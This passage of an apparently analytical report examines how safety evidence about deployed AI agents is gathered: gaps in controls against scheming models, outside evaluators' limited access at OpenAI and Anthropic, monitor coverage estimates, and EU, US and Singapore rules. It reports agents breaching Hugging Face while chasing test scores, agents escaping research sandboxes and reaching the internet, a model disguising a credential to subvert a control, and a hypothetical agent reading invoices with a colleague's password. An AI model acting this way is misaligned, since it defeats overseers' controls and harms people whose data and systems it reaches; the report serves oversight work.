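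Controls work well against a model's honest mistakes, but a scheming model would deliberately exploit their gaps. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not protect against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed. They call Auto-review a compromise and want agents whose own common sense and resistance to attack would justify giving them an employee's permissions.

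Anthropic says it doesn't currently see its models pursuing goals of their own in practice, which favours the case for controls. But an agent can look for gaps in those controls without having a hidden goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to score well on a test. The 2.35 figure is based on an even spread of attempts, which is therefore a risky assumption for any agent with a hard task and plenty of time.

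Controls are therefore a sound basis for using an imperfect model when the worst action they don't cover would do little harm or could be undone, such as when the agent can change only its own copy of the invoice program, but a weak one when a single uncovered run could expose every customer's data. Either way, the developer should report the ten attempts as well as the 2.35 that got through, because the attempts better predict what the model will do when connected to a new tool that the safeguards don't yet cover.

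## How much can outside evaluators see?

Evaluators outside OpenAI cannot verify the reported count of only 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks. They would need the employees' sessions, the pre-release model, the simulated tools and the monitor's records, all of which OpenAI holds. A public benchmark is much easier to check, because anyone can put the same questions to a released model and compare the scores. Outsiders can make rough forecasts from public chat collections such as WildChat, but these contain no data on how a company's agents behave on its own network.

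Most runtime evidence reaches the public through the developer. An outside evaluator can check it only as far as the developer allows, and the developer may also have some control over what the evaluator publishes.

### Five levels of access

| Level of access | What an evaluator can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How a released model answers and acts | Its behaviour before release and in other people's work |
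| Unreleased model | What the model can do before customers get it | Its reasoning, and how staff already use it |
| Raw reasoning | Written signs of deception or deliberate underperformance | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions | Whether the documents are accurate and complete |
| Work inside the company | Whether monitors and controls work as described | Whatever the terms of the visit exclude |

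METR has worked at every level. At the lowest, METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 with no involvement from the companies.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the next two levels. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organisations early versions of it, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and let several read its chain of thought. In return, according to the contract excerpts OpenAI released, evaluators had to get its written approval before publishing. The contracts also treated the output of unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information, so evaluators would have needed permission to quote it.

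At the fourth level, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that a later Anthropic report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey of how the company used its models internally. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Readers have to trust METR about evidence they cannot examine, though this is better than having only Anthropic's word.

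Other schemes divide access differently. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, defined by AVERI, an organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

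Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about the models' capabilities, how it used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, got the companies' approval to disclose certain non-public details, and then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

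METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which roughly correspond to a model's abilities, its propensities and the controls around it. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the deployments' plausible robustness to increase substantially within months.

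METR acknowledges compromises behind the report. A company could leave the pilot without public notice at any point before approving its disclosures. If a company with alarming results had left, readers would have seen a report on the remaining companies and would not have known that one was missing. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, to preserve its working relationships. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

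METR stands by its conclusions and found no important redactions beyond those it noted. But these compromises would mostly make the companies look safer than they were. We can therefore be more confident that small rogue deployments were plausible than that agents could not make them robust.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each had one researcher at OpenAI to test how well the company monitored its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

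The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. According to the broadcaster CNA, they also estimated that only about 75 to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this.

OpenAI had already said that it monitored most of its internal coding agents. The outside estimate is more useful than "most", but it is still wide: the share of traffic that no monitor could have checked could be anywhere from 6% to about 24%. Eligibility is also only an upper limit on what a monitor catches, because a monitor can miss misbehaviour in the traffic it checks. The estimate covers the monitoring system up to and including 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding that system during the exercise.

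OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not disclose the redactions on their own. The two organisations agreed to these terms for a pilot and expect more openness in future.

Outside evaluators can also miss evidence without knowing it. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach but spent six, over three visits. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. The researchers also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, but that they had worried about discouraging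 developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

### Anthropic's arrangements since its pledge

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed evaluators' "editorial independence" days later.

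Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters (in a story carried by The Indian Express) that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the evaluator's access would be "comparable to an employee's", though the details were still to be settled. Part of its job is to verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

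Under an arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about a few subjects.

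Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier. By 5 November, it had published reviews of two sections of that report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research and development.

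### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, with access to versions of the model from that run and the monitoring records. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors depends on agreeing its scope.
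- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The two intend a follow-on of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Apollo's work is the most ambitious test of a safety argument among the four. As thezvi quotes the plan, Apollo will assess four claims in two stages:

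1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If Apollo finds no attempts in the records, there may have been none, or the models may have left too little in their written reasoning for anyone to recognise an attempt. OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The third claim also depends on how much internal traffic the monitors covered. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining claims, and will list the questions it could not assess.

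The table compares the terms of three of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Contact with staff | Much as between colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may cite infeasibility, security or intellectual property | Selected models and documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
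| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly | Redaction of confidential information; attestation for what staff say | Redaction of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

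A separate rule covers what Apollo learns in conversation. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule can prevent Apollo from publishing an engineer's mistake, but a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm something can't tell whether it was wrong, a trade secret or embarrassing.

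Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* similarly details the access its evaluators will have. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model and its raw reasoning, and will report publicly which requests for further access OpenAI declined. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's managers will not be the only people who see them.

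### Do the agreements meet OpenAI's pledge?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her criticism and explains that if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore can't raise a concern about the company with Apollo in private.

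Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. The three have a dispute with the company, but they know its dealings with evaluators first-hand. Korbak was its technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach.

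Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve members of the research teams, choose which staff they speak to and withhold information on broad grounds. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though thezvi considers such checks the main purpose of embedded evaluators. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

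OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request an official statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

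Security is a better reason to limit evaluators' access than the lack of standards. Reuters reports that both companies feared evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Thieves can also target evaluators. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality for information. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents, including one in which attackers stole a key to public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case, but the incidents make the companies' caution easier to understand.

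Security concerns justify on-site devices, background checks and some redactions. They are a weaker reason to stop employees from speaking to an assessor in confidence, when the assessor has signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI can review the report before publication. The lack of standards also explains little of this restriction, since Anthropic had agreed to much broader contact with METR a month earlier. METR had also proposed private staff interviews the day before that agreement became public.

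OpenAI's new terms are better than its 2025 contracts, which required written approval for every publication, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, finds the METR agreement extremely narrow but considers the four collaborations reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. Even Anthropic's terms exclude model architecture, which can matter for safety, as the concern about Astra's reported looped design showed.

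### Independence and the limits of six people

Broad access does not make an evaluator independent, because developers still choose who gets it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR did not mean to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Evaluators have written a letter asking for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it.

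Money is another source of pressure. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs. Accenture's position is less clear-cut because it helps businesses deploy AI, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on expanding their evaluation work. Anthropic's four conditions for evaluators are expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and economic and operational independence.

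An independent team with full access would have far more material than it could read. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get teams of examiners with decades of established process. At five minutes a run, six people working 40 hours a week would need about 49 weeks to read the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched for incidents in July. If they read a random 10,000, they would have about a 36% chance of including at least one of the six runs that led to break-ins.

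Evaluators can have AI agents do the reading, as METR and Redwood did for much of their work on the Hugging Face breach. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

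## What do laws and standards require of agents in use?

Unlike embedded evaluators, who see only what a developer has agreed to show them, a regulator can demand records and punish a company that withholds them, but only where a law applies. The laws differ in who must produce evidence and when. The European Union has the most detailed rules on evidence from use, but they cover only certain uses of AI, and most of them will not apply until December 2027. American state laws focus on the developers of the most powerful models. Singapore's framework is written specifically for agents, but it is voluntary.

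### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI for sensitive uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them, but calls this view preliminary. An agent's risk class therefore depends on the job it does, not on the model inside it. In an example from AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, an agent that summarises internal documents may carry few duties until someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank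 applicants.

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. For high-risk systems, the duties that produce evidence from use are logging, human oversight, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these records are meant to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has substantially changed, support the provider's monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. For most systems, the Article prescribes these purposes but doesn't list the fields to record, so the provider has to decide whether an agent's log needs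 the arguments of each tool call or the model's reasoning.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough to meet the requirement, because many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and who was supposed to check it. For example, the approvals at Manji's start-up could have come from him or his agent. It is uncertain whether a court would read Article 12 as requiring information about delegation and checking, since the article's wording concerns events in the system.

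Providers must keep the logs under their control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs also under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would have been long enough for Anthropic, which found April's break-ins in July. The limit to logs "under their control" is important when an agent runs on a developer's servers, because the company using the agent may hold little more than the final messages.

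**Human oversight.** The provider has to design the system so that a person can understand and override its output and stop the system. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof. It recommends a named reviewer, a defined trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved.

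This would be much better evidence than a chart, but it would not show that the reviewer refuses dangerous requests. Most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to refuse them. The Act does not set a minimum refusal rate for a company's reviewers.

*Post-market monitoring* means collecting and reviewing experience of a system in use to find anything that needs correcting. Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, a provider must do this "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The attack on Hugging Face, which agents joined after reading one another's messages, shows why testing each agent alone may not be enough.

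The provider writes a monitoring plan and includes it in the system's technical documentation. The Commission originally had the power to impose a standard template for this plan. In July 2026 the EU removed that power to give providers more flexibility, and instead asked the Commission for guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Without a mandatory template, one provider could count attempted violations while another counts only completed ones, and a regulator could not compare their figures.

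**Serious incidents.** Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
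- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but the limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This would probably prevent an agent's provider from replacing the model or its instructions without telling the authorities if the old configuration had not been preserved.

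The definition of a serious incident depends on harm, so it excludes much of what safety researchers want to know. A near miss like the destructive command that timed out at OpenAI would not count, even in a high-risk system, although it would be valuable evidence about the model. The reporting deadlines also start only when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider that took three months to find a break-in could wait another two weeks and still report on time, if it had not established the link between its system and the incident sooner. Article 72 partly corrects for this by requiring providers to monitor their systems.

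### A postponed start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the core rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators did this mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities and assessment bodies.

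The duty to report incidents starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. The Omnibus did not postpone that Article, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so in practice the duty covers no systems until those rules apply. The Act also told the Commission to issue guidance on incidents by 2 August 2025, but companies were still without final guidance when the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September.

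Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption suits products that rarely change better than it suits agents, because developers frequently replace an agent's model, add tools and loosen permissions. Each of these could count as a significant change, but the Omnibus sets no threshold for agents.

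### Who may inspect the evidence?

National market surveillance authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility where the same company or corporate group developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as with Codex and Claude Code. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, law enforcement and AI in regulated products. The AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider, so national authorities supervise customers that use Codex.

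The AI Office's powers go well beyond what OpenAI's embedded evaluators have obtained. Its inspectors may enter business premises and copy records. They may also ask any member of staff, not just those on an approved list, to explain facts and documents relevant to the inspection. The Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system and to retain data, and it can appoint independent experts and auditors.

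Inspectors may enter only premises in the EU, but the leading American developers do most of their work elsewhere. Inspectors can also enforce only the duties that apply to a given system. If a coding agent is not high-risk, the AI Office can supervise it but cannot demand the logs and monitoring plan that high-risk systems must have.

### Duties of model providers

Separate rules have applied since August 2025 to companies that supply general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with the models. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The Act treats the most capable models as posing *systemic risk*. Their providers must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the systemic risks, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it belongs in this group.

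Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* points out that the draft guidance does not address this reporting duty, which is distinct from the one for high-risk systems. The details come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drew up in 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers may rely on it to show that they meet their obligations, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they do.

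Three parts of the Code are relevant to evidence from use. Under the first, on evaluation, signatories should test a model with tools and a harness equivalent to those in the products that will use it, and with the methods a capable attacker would use. A developer that planned to sell an agent would therefore fall short of the Code if it tested only the bare model.

Second, signatories monitor their models after release. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, privacy-preserving analysis of logs and checks on parts of the model that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought. Signatories also give independent evaluators access to the released model for this purpose. The Code does not require deployment simulation or published prevalence rates, though a developer could use either in its monitoring.

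The third part sets deadlines for incident reports. They are similar to those for high-risk systems, but add a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies itself out of the developer's control. The Code therefore suits the kind of failure that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 better than the high-risk rules do.

### Does EU law reach internal deployment?

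The EU AI Act applies only partly to unreleased models. It does not cover research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Frequently Asked Questions* repeats this exemption. The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. It still covers testing in real-world conditions, but the pre-release exemption otherwise fits much of what a laboratory does with an unreleased model.

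The argument for coverage is that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. If a developer's Dublin office used an unreleased agent to screen job applicants, this would look like ordinary use rather than research, and the high-risk rules could apply from December 2027. Those rules would not cover the same agent helping engineers in San Francisco with their code, because it would be used outside the EU and coding help is not a high-risk use.

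The duties for general-purpose models generally depend on the model being on the EU market. The preamble to the Act excludes a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, so a model that is never released could fall outside these duties. For models that are covered, signatories to the Code commit to assessing risk throughout the model's life, so their evidence may include some internal use from before release.

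The boundary matters in cases like the Hugging Face breach, where an unreleased model did most of the damage. The EU's duty to report incidents may still have applied because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, played a smaller part.

### Incident reports and audits in the United States

California's SB 53 imposes the clearest legal duty on internal deployment. The state's emergency services office, Cal OES (2025), lists the law as signed on 29 September 2025 and in effect from 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

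Large developers must send the emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months or on another written schedule, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A summary might therefore cover whether internal agents could escape control but omit how often they read files without permission.

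Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition concerns physical or catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if no harm occurs, unless it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

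This comes closer than anything else in these laws to requiring reports on a model's propensity, but it is hard to apply. For example, OpenAI's long-running model subverted a control by disguising a credential, but told the user. OpenAI would have to decide whether the episode indicated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably conclude that it didn't, and the state might then never hear of it.

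According to Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain statement of what happened, and must indicate whether internal use was involved. This is enough to alert the state, but not to estimate how often such incidents occur, because the report need not include the number of comparable runs.

The public will see even less, because the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025) explains that legislators and the governor will receive the reports, possibly with companies' trade secrets removed. From 2027, the emergency services office will also produce a report on the incidents reported to it. The office gets summaries and short statements from developers, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand the underlying records.

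New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline for large developers to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Anthropic took twice that long to announce its three break-ins. A short deadline gets a warning out sooner, but developers will often have to file the first report before they know the cause. OpenAI and its outside investigators published their accounts of the Hugging Face breach more than a month after it was discovered.

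Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check things an incident report leaves out, such as whether monitoring covers the agents a developer says it covers. METR and Redwood found gaps of this kind at OpenAI, which suggests such checks would be worthwhile. The value of an audit will depend on whether auditors can choose which records to examine.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI systems. Developers with a certificate would gain a defence against some claims for injury or damage. This could create demand for good evidence from systems in use, but it could also lead developers to seek the least demanding certifier unless the state checked the certifiers' work.

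### Voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary technical standards and guidance, so its work described here does not oblige companies to produce safety evidence. In 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for agents, including their security. NIST has also proposed work on how to identify agents and authorise their actions, and has described the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment.

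Standards for agents could still become important. The EU postponed its rules partly because it lacked agreed standards, and when a law requires "appropriate" logging, each company has to interpret the word itself. A common standard for agent identity would let people reading a log distinguish a person's approvals from those an agent submitted. A standard for monitoring could require a company to publish its monitor's recall alongside the number of flags it raises.

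Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but its advice is more concrete than the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems because it is based on what agents do.

The framework first advises companies to limit risk before an agent starts work. They should consider how sensitive its data is and whether its actions can be reversed, then give it only the tools and access that its task needs. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department that is accountable for it. For the invoice repair, the agent would have an account that lets it edit the code and run the tests but not log in to the customer database.

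Singapore's framework recommends that companies divide responsibilities clearly among developers, suppliers and users, and require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. Because people may trust an agent too readily, it also recommends training reviewers and checking whether their oversight works. The EU also requires trained overseers, but Singapore's framework addresses approval fatigue more directly.

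Under the framework, companies should test whether an agent completes its task, follows policy and uses its tools correctly, in conditions similar to those of real use. They should then release it gradually and keep monitoring it, with alerts and a way to stop it. These practices are close to what the evidence from 2026 supports. But the framework gives no regulator the power to demand the test results, so its effect depends on whether companies choose to follow it and whether customers ask for proof.

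| Instrument | Main evidence | Status | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs, oversight arrangements, monitoring plan and data, serious-incident reports | Binding | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Evaluations and serious-incident reports | Binding | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
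| EU Code of Practice | Tests matched to expected use, monitoring after release, incident reports | Voluntary | 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Critical-incident reports; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use | Binding | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Binding | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Binding | Audits from 2028 |
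| NIST and its Center | None required; guidance and standards in development | Voluntary | Work under way in 2026 |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Tests before release, records of oversight, continuous monitoring | Voluntary | January 2026 |

### The invoice repair under these rules

Suppose a German company uses the coding agent, which a large Californian developer built on its own leading model. The agent logs in to the customer database with a colleague's password, reads 20 invoices and correctly repairs the test.

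EU law requires the developer to evaluate the model for systemic risk, and if the developer has signed the Code, it also has to monitor the model after release. It probably doesn't have to report this event to anyone. Twenty invoices fall far short of California's definition of a catastrophe, and the agent didn't deceive its developer. In the EU, the developer might have to consider whether the access breached people's right to data protection, but it may never learn what happened, because the trace may exist only on the customer's computers.

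The company using the agent has fewer duties under the AI Act. Repairing invoice software isn't one of the sensitive uses, so the company doesn't have to keep the log for six months or appoint a trained overseer, even after December 2027. It does have to support its staff's knowledge of AI, whatever the risk class. The Omnibus softened this duty in July, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that any particular engineer will understand what a permission prompt allows.

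Data protection law matters more here because it applies to the customers' names and amounts regardless of the agent's risk class, and it may require the company to report the access to the data protection authority. To decide whether to report it, the company needs to know what the agent read, whether the data went anywhere else and who could see it. The AI Act does not require the company to keep a trace that would show this for an ordinary coding agent, but the company's data protection duties may give it a good reason to keep one.

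If a manager asks the same agent to rank engineers for promotion using the code's history, that is an employment use and would probably count as high-risk from December 2027. The company would have to tell the engineers and their representatives before using the agent this way, assign a competent overseer, monitor the agent and keep its logs. It could also become the agent's legal provider, because it gave a general tool a high-risk purpose, and would then be responsible for the monitoring plan and incident reports.

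Several failures would still not be covered by these reporting duties. If the agent deleted the invoice test and nobody lost money, that would not count as a serious incident. If a network block stopped 500 of its attempts to open the database in a month, there would be no harm to report, although the developer would learn a great deal from those attempts. Even if the agent caused reportable harm, the authorities would learn about only one event at one company. Estimating how often such agents misuse passwords would require figures from many customers' ordinary, harmless runs. Customers have no duty to send those figures, and the developer may have promised not to store them.

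## What do developers commit to when they promise safe deployment?

Where the law requires little, as with the invoice repair, a developer's own promises matter more. Developers make them in safety frameworks, in announcements and, since September 2026, in an accord signed at the White House. Outsiders can hold a company to a promise only if some observation would show that it had broken the promise.

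### Five common phrases

"Iterative deployment" means releasing a system in stages and learning from each stage before starting the next. Before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) named it as one of the foundations of its safety framework. A developer keeps this promise if what it learns at one stage can change the next, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. Widening access on schedule regardless of what went wrong for earlier users breaks the promise. The developer decides how large each stage is, how long it lasts and what result would stop the expansion.

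"Defence in depth" means using several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, applies the phrase to a model's whole life, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. To judge this promise, an outsider would need to know how often an action that gets past one layer also gets past the others.

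OpenAI looked for such gaps in autumn 2026 by having teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, weaknesses in software and settings let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. However, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is some evidence that the monitors work when other layers fail, but it doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

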